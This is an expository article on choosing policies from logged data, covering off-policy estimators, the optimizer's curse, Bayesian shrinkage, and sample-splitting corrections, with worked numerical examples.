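# The optimizer's curse and pessimism in choosing policies from logged data

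## Choosing a policy from logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. A streaming service that has recommended playlists on its home page for a year has a record of who visited, what the page showed and whether the visitor pressed play. When its engineers build a new recommender, they can use that record to estimate how often visitors would press play under the new system before showing it to anyone. Hospitals hold similar records of patients, treatments and recoveries. The usual motive, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) give in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, is that a live trial can be costly, unethical or harmful to the people in it.

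There are usually several candidate rules, and someone has to pick one and tell a manager or a regulator what it will achieve. The obvious procedure is to estimate each candidate's performance and pick the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the winning estimate tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. One family of remedies for this curse, called *pessimism*, ranks candidates by a value they probably exceed.

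### The records and the candidates

Each record holds a situation $x$, the action $a$ taken in it, and the outcome $r$, a number that is higher when things went better. The outcomes of the other actions are missing. For example, a doctor learns how a patient did on the treatment she prescribed, but not how the same patient would have done on another. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a *contextual bandit* problem, in which situations arrive independently of one another and actions do not affect later situations.

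A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may involve chance, so the general notation is $\pi(a\mid x)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The *behaviour policy*, written $\beta$ here, is the one that was in force when the data were logged; many authors call it the logging policy. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome it would obtain if it were in use:

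$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big],$$

where $q(x,a)$ is the true average outcome of action $a$ in situation $x$. Nobody knows $q$, which is why the value needs estimating.

The *support* of the behaviour policy is the set of situation-action pairs it could produce, those with $\beta(a\mid x)>0$. An action that the policy never takes in a situation is *unsupported* there. *Coverage* is how much of the logged data bears on the pairs that a given policy would visit, so unlike support it comes in degrees. A simulation by Douglas and colleagues shows how much coverage can matter. Their candidate policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 items. One log came from a policy that showed all 10,000 items equally often, so only about one record in a thousand concerned an item the candidate would show. The other came from a policy that showed the ten items with the highest rough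 predictions. A thousand records from the second log gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from the first.

A made-up log with four actions can illustrate most of the difficulties. Its situations are all alike, every outcome is a success (1) or a failure (0), and the candidate policies are "always A", "always B" and so on.

| Action | Times taken | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 5,400 | 0.60 |
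| B | 900 | 567 | 0.63 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| D | 0 | none recorded | unknown |

The behaviour policy itself achieved 0.603 on average. C has support but hardly any coverage. D has no support: the old rule excluded it.

### Three families of estimator

**Reweighting.** If the behaviour policy took an action one time in ten and the candidate would always take it, each record of that action can stand in for ten. Inverse propensity scoring applies this idea to every record:

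$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

The estimate does not use a model of outcomes. For it to be unbiased, the analyst must know the probabilities $\beta$, the behaviour policy must give positive probability to every action the candidate might take, and the candidate must be statistically independent of the records used in the formula. The analyst can meet the last condition by splitting the data, using one part to find the candidate and the other to estimate its value.

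The drawback of weighting is high variance, because rare actions get very large weights. Suppose the old rule took C with probability 0.001. Each record of C then has a weight of 1,000, and the estimate for "always C" is 8,000/9,910, or 0.807. If C had happened to come up 20 times in the same number of records, with 16 successes, the estimate would have been 1.61, which is impossible for a success rate. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a common fix, which is to divide by the total weight instead of $n$. This gives 0.80 in both cases.

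Unsupported actions cause a different problem. The reweighted estimate for "always D" is zero because no record contributes to it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that in general the estimate omits the candidate's rewards from unsupported actions, as if those rewards were all zero. When outcomes are successes and failures, zero is the worst possible score, so the error counts against D. But if rewards are penalties from −1 to 0, the error favors policies that choose unsupported actions, because zero is then the best possible score. In their example, a good policy has a true value of −0.1, and a bad one that chooses unsupported actions 60% of the time has a true value of −0.7. If those actions all have a reward of −1, the estimate omits −0.6 and the bad policy also scores −0.1. More data of the same kind would not separate the two.

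**Prediction.** The *direct method* fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ of the average outcome and reads the candidate's value off the model:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

This estimate doesn't require knowing the old probabilities, and its variance is usually much lower. It is unbiased if the model's errors average out to zero over the actions the candidate would take, and if the candidate is independent of both the model and the data. In the four-action log, the natural model is the table's last column, which is about as good as an estimator can be there. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) finds that, without contexts, plain sample means come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable worst-case error when the number of actions is small, while the basic reweighted estimate can do arbitrarily worse.

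Real situations differ, though, so the model has to generalise. Dudík and colleagues note that analysts typically fit it without regard to the candidate, so it may be accurate for choices the candidate never makes and poor for those it makes often. The model will also produce an estimate for D, perhaps because D resembles B in some recorded feature. That estimate may be right, but no record in the log can confirm it. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) makes the general point that such data carry no information about the rewards of actions the logging policy never chose.

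The direct method is nevertheless the usual choice in at least one field. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identified 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions.

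**The doubly robust combination.** This estimator starts from the model's prediction and then uses the records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket is the model's error on a logged outcome, and the weight rescales that error to match how often the candidate would take the action. If support holds and the candidate is independent of the data, the estimate is unbiased when either the model or the logging probabilities are correct. Dudík and colleagues show that when both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. Suppose that every action succeeds 60% of the time, that the model overstates this by 0.10, and that each true logging probability is 90% of the recorded one. The direct method is then off by 0.10, reweighting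 by 0.06, and the doubly robust estimate by only 0.01.

The experimenters tested reweighting, the doubly robust estimator and the direct method on nine public classification datasets. They treated a classifier's guess as the action and revealed only whether one randomly picked guess was right. Because they had the full answers, they could compute the true value and compare the estimates with it. Over 500 repetitions, reweighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, as expected when the probabilities of picking each guess are known exactly. The doubly robust estimator had smaller errors overall. The direct method, which used a linear model that fitted poorly, had a much larger bias.

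The doubly robust correction applies only to actions with records, and D has none, so the estimate for "always D" is just the model's prediction.

### Sequences of decisions

A doctor who treats a patient over several months makes a series of decisions, and each treatment changes the patient's condition at the next visit. Reinforcement learning is the study of such problems. The situation at step $t$ is the *state* $s_t$, the immediate outcome is the *reward* $r_t$, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one). The value of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards, $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. Reinforcement learning is usually online, meaning that the learner improves by trying actions and seeing what happens. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*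 (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the *offline* kind as learning from a fixed dataset without collecting more data.

The *Q-function* takes over the role of $q$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

It is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For a single decision, it is $q(x,a)$.

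Reweighting extends to sequences in principle, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extends the doubly robust estimator to them as well, keeping it unbiased. But the weight of a logged sequence is the product of the weights at every step, which can grow fast as sequences get longer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses by tossing a fair coin and the candidate always takes the first action. Over 20 steps, only about one logged sequence in a million matches the candidate's actions, though even a modest log would contain enough data to estimate the effect of each action. Methods that estimate the Q-function can use such a log because they can learn from single steps instead of whole matching sequences. They still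 need data on the states and actions that the candidate would visit.

### An inflated promise and a poor choice

Each of these estimators evaluates one fixed policy. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) uses the term offline policy selection for the separate task of ranking a list of candidate policies using a fixed dataset. *Greedy selection* ranks them by point estimate and ignores uncertainty. On the four-action log it picks C, with an estimated success rate of 0.80, unless a model predicts a higher rate for D.

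This can go wrong in two ways. Let $\hat\pi$ be the chosen policy. *Disappointment* is its estimated value minus its true value, $\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)$. *Regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the chosen policy, $\max_\pi V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)$. To see how they differ, suppose that A and B are truly worth 0.60 and 0.63, leave out D for now, and let the true rate of C vary.

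| True rate of C | Disappointment if C is chosen | Regret if C is chosen | Regret if B is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |

In the middle row, C is the right choice, but its promised success rate is still badly wrong. Someone who reported 0.65 and still chose C would have no disappointment and no regret, so correcting the reported number can matter a good deal even when it doesn't change the choice. Choosing B never leads to disappointment in this table, but in the first row it forgoes 17 successes in every hundred decisions.

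The two quantities are related all the same. Under greedy selection the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy $\pi^*$, and a line of algebra then gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the estimate for the best candidate falls below its true value, and the second is the disappointment. Greedy selection can therefore pick a worse policy only if the estimate is too high for the policy it picks or too low for the best candidate.

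Whether greedy selection is right about C is harder to judge than the ranking suggests. An action that truly succeeds 60% of the time will produce eight or more successes in ten tries about one time in six, so C's record is quite compatible with C being no better than A. The record is also compatible with C being much the best of the three, and having only ten tries is not evidence against it. The log is even less informative about D. If D belongs on the list and would succeed 90% of the time, choosing C carries a regret of 0.10 even if C's true success rate is 0.80, and nothing in the log would reveal this.

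## How much the highest estimate overstates, and how to shrink it

C's estimated success rate of 0.80 may be too high simply because it is the highest in the table. An analyst who knows how noisy the estimates are can calculate how far the highest one exceeds its true value on average, and can correct all of them with a Bayesian calculation that pulls each one towards a typical value. The correction sometimes changes which candidate looks best.

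### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Suppose that every candidate's estimate is unbiased, so that its errors would average out to zero over many logs of the same kind. Greedy selection picks $\hat\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the truly best candidate. In any one log,

$$\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $\pi^*$, and the right one because no candidate has a higher estimate than $\hat\pi$. Over many logs, the last difference averages zero because $\pi^*$ is the same in all of them and its estimate is unbiased. The disappointment, on the left, therefore averages zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is strictly positive whenever noise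 can lead to a wrong choice.

Although each candidate's estimate is unbiased, the winner's estimate tends to be too high, because the winner varies between logs and each candidate tends to win in logs where its own estimate is too high. C may win in one log after a lucky run, and B may win in another where C was unlucky.

The middle term of the inequality is useful too. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that it differs from the disappointment by exactly the regret:

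$$\text{disappointment}=\text{regret}+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi^*)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the winner's estimate minus the highest true value among the candidates. When the estimates are unbiased, this term averages zero or more, so expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret. If greedy selection overstates the winner's value by 0.05 on average, it loses at most 0.05 on average by sometimes picking the wrong candidate.

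The idea predates the term "optimizer's curse". In auctions, the winning bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth. Bastani and colleagues trace the term for this, the "winner's curse", to a 1971 study by Capen, Clapp and Campbell. Smith and Winkler cite K. C. Brown's 1974 note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the difference between a chosen option's actual result and the decision-maker's estimate.

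### The number of candidates

Smith and Winkler begin with three options whose true value is 0. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three are negative, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and the chosen option is worth 0, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. Regret is zero because the options are equally good.

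With $K$ such options, the expected disappointment is the average of the largest of $K$ normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for it, which for the largest draw is

$$c_K=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\phi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draw falls below $x$. Evaluating it numerically gives the middle column below. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of 1, the expected disappointment is $c_K\sigma$.

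| Number of options | Expected disappointment | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Chen and Tyler's (1999) approximation, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/K})$, avoids numerical integration and is within 0.03 of the exact figure for 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 options.

The last column is an upper limit that also shows how slowly the problem grows. Let $M$ be the largest of the $K$ errors $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$. For any positive number $t$,

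$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^K\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big]=K e^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M]\le \ln K/t+t/2$, and the right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. This bound holds even if the errors are dependent.

An engineer who tests 1,000 recommenders instead of 10 roughly doubles the overstatement. Noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so it would take about 4.4 times as much data to bring the overstatement back to its original size.

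### Spread, shared errors and unequal noise

Candidates are seldom all equally good. When one is far ahead of the rest, it wins almost every time, and a candidate that always wins has an unbiased estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with unit noise, but the disappointment figures in the 2006 paper were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them with larger ones:

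| $\Delta$ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old figures still circulate (Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce them), and they make the curse look much easier to avoid than it is. At $\Delta=1$, where the options are one standard deviation apart, the correct figure is more than twice the paper's.

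As the spread grows, expected regret rises and then falls, while disappointment only falls. For two candidates with unit noise and a gap of $\Delta$ between them, a formula in Berman and colleagues reduces to an expected regret of $\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/\sqrt2)$. This starts at zero, peaks at about 0.24 when the gap is slightly more than one standard deviation, and falls back towards zero. At the peak, the candidates differ enough for a wrong choice to matter but are close enough for noise to hide the difference. Disappointment falls from 0.56 at no gap to about 0.43 where regret peaks.

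The highest estimate overstates less when the options' errors are positively correlated. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates by half that amount on average. If the errors always agree, the higher estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overstatement is zero. When every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the figures for equally good options are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

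When an analyst evaluates several policies on the same log, the errors in the estimates are often correlated, especially if the policies take the same action in most situations. This correlation reduces the overstatement that comes from picking the highest estimate, but it does not remove errors common to all candidates. For example, a model that overstates every success rate by 0.10 does not change the ranking, but the winner's estimate is still 0.10 too high.

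Unequal noise is more troublesome. Suppose ten candidates are all worth 0, but nine have a noise of 0.1 and one has a noise of 1. The highest of the nine less noisy estimates averages about 0.15. The noisiest candidate's estimate is higher than all nine about 44% of the time, although the candidate is no better than the others, and it is then too high by about 0.9 on average. The average disappointment over all logs is about 0.48, compared with 0.15 if all ten candidates had a noise of 0.1.

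Regret is zero here only because the candidates are equally good. If the noisy one had a true value of −0.5, it would still be selected about a quarter of the time, with a regret of 0.5 each time. Greedy selection is therefore biased towards candidates that the log covers poorly. In the four-action log, the standard error of C's success rate is about 0.13, which is 8 times B's and 24 times A's.

### When a policy makes a choice for every group

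The number of candidate policies can be very large even if nobody lists them. With 20 groups of patients and two treatments, there are about a million possible policies, and an analyst who picks the treatment with the higher estimate in each group has in effect chosen the policy with the highest estimate of them all.

Suppose that the two treatments are equally good, that the 20 groups are the same size and that each group's two estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chosen treatment's estimate is then too high by $0.56\sigma$ on average in every group, so the estimate for the whole policy is too high by the same amount. The estimate for a policy fixed in advance would have a standard error of only $0.22\sigma$, because the errors of the 20 groups largely cancel. The overstatement doesn't cancel, because choosing the higher estimate favours upward errors in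 every group. It is 2.5 times the fixed policy's standard error, and the ratio would be larger with more groups.

In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls working on this version of the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. Their 2007 paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", studied trees in which chance determines the group and the decision-maker then picks one of two options. Like Smith and Winkler, whose paper they did not know of, they proposed a Bayesian correction. Gelman notes that his own paper has had three citations in almost twenty years, and he considers Smith and Winkler's better, partly because they made a stronger case that the problem matters.

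The overstatement can be large in realistic settings. Bastani and colleagues simulated matching refugees to cities, and designed the simulation so that no policy could produce more employment than random assignment. They optimised the assignment with a fitted model and then evaluated it with a model, which is a standard procedure, and estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem report gains of 22% to 75%.

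Bastani and colleagues also show that systematic errors in a fitted model, like noise, can inflate the estimated value of the chosen option, because optimisation favours options whose value the model overestimates. A biased model can therefore overstate by more than the figures for normally distributed noise.

The highest estimate also overstates when the policies form a continuous range. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data. The paper's correction estimates the bias mathematically and subtracts it, much as the Akaike criterion in statistics penalises a model for its number of parameters.

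### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values of such candidates. She then specifies how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the distribution of the true values given the data. She ranks the candidates by their posterior means and reports the winner's as its expected value.

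When both the prior and the noise are normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average. If the prior has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and candidate $k$'s estimate has noise $\sigma_k$, then

$$\bar V(\pi_k)=\alpha_k\hat V(\pi_k)+(1-\alpha_k)\,m,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}.$$

An accurate estimate stays almost where it was, while a noisy one moves most of the way to $m$. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

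For example, suppose ten candidates have true values that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates add noise of the same size. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, but that candidate's true value averages 1.09. Here $\alpha_k$ is one half, so the corrected estimate also averages 1.09 and the expected disappointment is zero.

This works even though the analyst selects the winner after seeing the data. Let $\hat\pi$ now be the policy with the highest posterior mean. Averaging over both the true values and the data,

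$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat\pi)-\bar V(\hat\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat\pi)\mid\text{data}\big]-\bar V(\hat\pi)\Big]=0.$$

The data determine which policy is $\hat\pi$. Its expected true value given those data is, by definition, its posterior mean, so the difference inside the outer brackets is zero for every possible dataset. When the analyst chooses, she knows the data but not the true values, and the posterior means are unbiased given the data, whereas the original estimates were unbiased given the true values.

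The guarantee holds only on average over the problems that the prior describes. If the three options in Smith and Winkler's example are all worth 0 and the analyst uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, she halves the estimates and still overstates the winner's value by 0.42 on average. Under that prior, such cases balance others in which the corrected estimate is too low.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that the corrected ranking produces better choices on average. A policy's posterior mean is its expected true value given the data, so no other rule, including greedy selection, can do better on average than choosing the policy with the highest posterior mean. This again assumes that the prior is right.

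### When the correction changes the choice

If all candidates share the same prior and the same noise, the correction moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the same point, so their order doesn't change. In the example with ten candidates, the best one has an average true value of 1.54 and the chosen one 1.09, so the regret is 0.45 with or without shrinkage.

When the noise is unequal, shrinking the estimates can change their order. In the earlier example with nine quiet candidates and one noisy one, suppose the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A quiet candidate with an estimate of 0.15 then has a posterior mean of 0.075. The noisy candidate with an estimate of 1 has a posterior mean of about 0.01, so it ranks below the quiet one even though its estimate is nearly seven times as high.

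The simulations by Berman and colleagues are consistent with this. The main simulations compared two treatments with equally large groups, so the noise was the same for both. Berman and colleagues recommend picking the treatment with the highest raw average to minimise regret. In a further simulation calibrated to a commercial platform for online experiments, shrinkage did best on mean squared error, a measure of how far the reported value is from the truth. When one treatment was clearly better than the other, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate.

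### The four-action log

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the usual prior for them is a beta distribution. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures to an action's record. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, the posterior mean is $(a+s)/(a+b+n)$.

The priors Beta(12, 8) and Beta(60, 40) both have a mean of 0.60, about what the old policy achieved. The first adds 20 imaginary records per action, and the second adds 100.

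| Action | Raw success rate | With Beta(12, 8) | With Beta(60, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| D | unknown | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The estimates for A and B hardly change, because their thousands or hundreds of real records outweigh the imaginary ones. C's estimate falls a lot because it has only ten real records. Under the Beta(12, 8) prior, C is still the best choice, with about a two-in-three chance of being better than B. Under the Beta(60, 40) prior, B ranks above C, though C still has about a 43% chance of being better.

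The order of B and C switches at about 61 imaginary records, which corresponds to success rates that vary across actions with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The choice between them therefore depends on how much success rates in this field usually differ from action to action. If differences of ten percentage points are common, eight successes in ten is decent evidence that C is good, but if the rates nearly always fall within a few points of each other, C's result is more plausibly luck.

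Shrinkage differs from pessimism because it pulls an estimate towards the prior mean, which can raise the estimate. For example, under a Beta(12, 8) prior, an action with 4 successes in 10 tries would go from 0.40 to 0.53. Shrinkage also ranks actions by their posterior means alone, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking. Under the same prior, C ranks first although its true rate is far less certain than B's.

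### Where the prior comes from

The best source is a record of similar decisions. A company that has tested two hundred changes to its home page knows roughly how much their effects vary, provided it kept the results of the failures too.

Without such a record, the analyst can estimate the prior from the candidates themselves, a method called *empirical Bayes*. In the version Berman and colleagues describe, the prior mean is the average of all the estimates, and the prior variance is the variance of the estimates minus the part that noise would explain.

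A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes of gold coins each have an estimate of their contents on the lid. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Greedy selection takes the box labeled 60. But the dice alone would produce nearly all the variation among the nine labels, so empirical Bayes shrinks the 60 to about 49, just below the exact 50. Each of the nine boxes actually held 45 coins.

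The method is much less reliable with few candidates. In the four-action log it can use only A, B and C. It estimates that true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, and it ranks C first at 0.71, ahead of B at 0.63. If just one of the 9,910 records had been different, so that C had succeeded seven times instead of eight, the method would have attributed all the variation to noise and given all three actions the same estimate. Berman and colleagues warn of this weakness. They also warn that if one candidate really is far better than the rest, shrinking its estimate towards their average understates its value.

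Smith and Winkler's compromise is to give the prior mean its own prior. The analyst then shrinks the estimates towards a point between her initial guess and the average of the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recommends this approach for people with vague knowledge of the true values.

### What a wrong prior does

If the prior is too wide, some of the curse remains. In the example with ten candidates, the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's true value averages 1.09. An analyst who believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 will shrink too little and report 1.74 on average. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.5, the average report is 0.44, which is too low by the same amount. Both analysts choose the same candidate because the noise is equal across candidates. In the four-action log, the noise differs between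 actions, so a similar disagreement about the prior determines whether B or C is chosen.

An extremely wide prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged, so choosing by them amounts to greedy selection. The proof that posterior means have no expected disappointment assumes that the true values really do vary that widely. Candidates would then be so far apart that noise would rarely change the winner, and there would be little disappointment to correct. An analyst who uses a wide prior only because she knows little does not have that guarantee. The direct remedy for doubts about the prior is to value the chosen policy on data that played no part in choosing it.

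A prior can also describe the wrong group. If A and B are two doses of an old drug and C is a new type of drug, the success rates of A and B are a poor guide to how far C's rate might differ from theirs.

The log has no records of D, so D's estimate stays at its prior mean of 0.60 in both columns, below B's. If the analyst had given untried actions a prior mean of 0.65, D would have beaten B under either prior, and also C under the tighter one. Judging whether 0.60 or 0.65 is more accurate requires facts from outside the log, such as how D performed elsewhere and why the old rule excluded it.

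## Valuing the chosen policy on fresh data

An analyst who distrusts her prior can hold out part of the log when choosing a policy, then use it to estimate the chosen policy's value. If the estimator is unbiased, this removes the overstatement on average. Splitting the log also makes both the choice and the estimate less precise, because each uses less data. The method can fail badly if the estimator is itself a model fitted to the data.

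### Splitting the log

The analyst divides the records at random into a training part and a test part. On the training part she can fit models and compare as many candidates as she likes, until she settles on one policy $\hat\pi$. She then applies the reweighting formula to the test part, for that policy only, and reports the result. Given the training part, $\hat\pi$ is a fixed policy and the test records had no influence on which one it is, so

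$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{test}}(\hat\pi)\mid\text{training part}\big]=V(\hat\pi).$$

If C won because of a lucky run in the training part, that luck does not carry over to the test part. Expected disappointment is therefore zero whatever the training part contains, and this requires no assumption about how good the candidates usually are. The analyst still needs to know the logging probabilities, and the behaviour policy must support the chosen actions. Fresh records of the same kind contain no information about D.

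Splitting the log in half removes the bias however many options there are, but it makes the estimate less precise. Suppose several equally good options have estimates with a standard error of 1 on the whole log. On half the log the standard error is 1.41, which is also the typical (root-mean-square) error of the test estimate. With three options, the highest estimate on the whole log is too high by 0.85 on average, but its typical error is only 1.13. With ten options, its typical error is 1.65. Splitting gives the smaller typical error only when there are about six or more options.

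Splitting the log also makes it more likely that the wrong policy is chosen. If two options differ by 1 in true value, greedy selection picks the worse one 24% of the time on the whole log and 31% of the time on half of it. In the four-action log, half the records would include about five of C. A success rate from five records has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to confirm that C is better than B.

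The guarantee covers one policy. If the analyst evaluates ten finalists on the test part and reports whichever does best there, she is choosing on the test part, and the optimizer's curse applies again. For ten equally good options, the highest test estimate is too high on average by 1.54 times the test noise. That is 2.18 times the whole log's noise, compared with 1.54 times if she had not split the log. The same bias builds up more slowly when a team tests a policy, dislikes the result, revises the policy and tests again on the same records. An analyst who expects a second round needs a third part of the log that neither round has used.

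### Corrections that use the whole log

Some statistical methods use the same records to choose a policy and evaluate it, then correct for the choice. One approach, *inference on winners*, calculates how high the winner's estimate would tend to be given that it won. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey for this approach.

In a simple version, two candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The winner's estimate is 2.0 and the runner-up's is 1.5. Because the winner had to beat 1.5, its estimate follows a bell curve with everything below 1.5 cut off. The corrected value is the true value at which 2.0 would be the median of that truncated curve, which is 0.93. If the runner-up had scored −1, the corrected value would be almost 2.0, because a candidate that far ahead needed little luck to win.

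This calculation works poorly when the top two estimates are close. With a runner-up at 1.9, the corrected value is about −4.8, far below either estimate. A poor candidate that wins would be expected to win by a small margin such as 0.1, so the calculation lowers the value after a narrow win, but the correction is extreme.

A second approach is to subtract an estimate of the average bias, as the criterion of Iyengar and colleagues does for decisions that depend smoothly on fitted parameters. Their problems minimise a cost, so the curse makes the reported cost too low. For the simplest case, in which the analyst picks the parameters with the lowest average cost on $n$ records, the shortfall is approximately

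$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[I^{-1}J\big].$$

Here $I$ measures how sharply the expected cost curves around its best point, and $J$ measures how much individual records differ in the direction they move the parameters. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The bias is large when a single record can move the decision a long way and improve its score by doing so.

For instance, suppose a shop sets its stock to the average demand over 100 past days, and its daily cost is the squared difference between stock and demand. If daily demand has a variance of 1, the expected average cost over those 100 days is 0.99, but the expected cost on a new day is 1.01. The formula gives this difference of 0.02 exactly.

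The correction requires solving the optimisation problem only once, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets each record aside in turn, requires solving it $n$ times. Five-fold cross-validation requires solving it only five times but is too pessimistic, because each decision comes from only 80% of the data. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 records, Iyengar and colleagues found that the uncorrected average understated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overstated it. The corrected average was close enough to the truth to identify the best setting. The theory does not apply directly to picking one item from a short list, because the decision then jumps instead of varying smoothly.

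Bastani and colleagues point out that both types of correction broadly assume each candidate's estimate is unbiased. This assumption holds when a company compares a few versions of a web page by their plain averages, but it usually fails when a fitted model predicts a separate outcome for each person.

### Cross-fitting the model or learning the policy again

Users of the doubly robust estimator often try a compromise called *cross-fitting*. They divide the log into several folds and predict the outcomes in each fold with a model fitted to the others. Every record then contributes to the estimate without influencing its own prediction. But if the policy was chosen using the whole log, it still depends on the outcomes used to evaluate it.

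In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) measured the error from using the same data to choose a policy and estimate its value. Each policy treats a fixed share of a population, choosing the people with the highest predicted benefit. In eight simulated settings with known true effects, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was too high by 6% to 39% of the true value. Cross-fitting only the outcome model made the error 16% to 36% larger.

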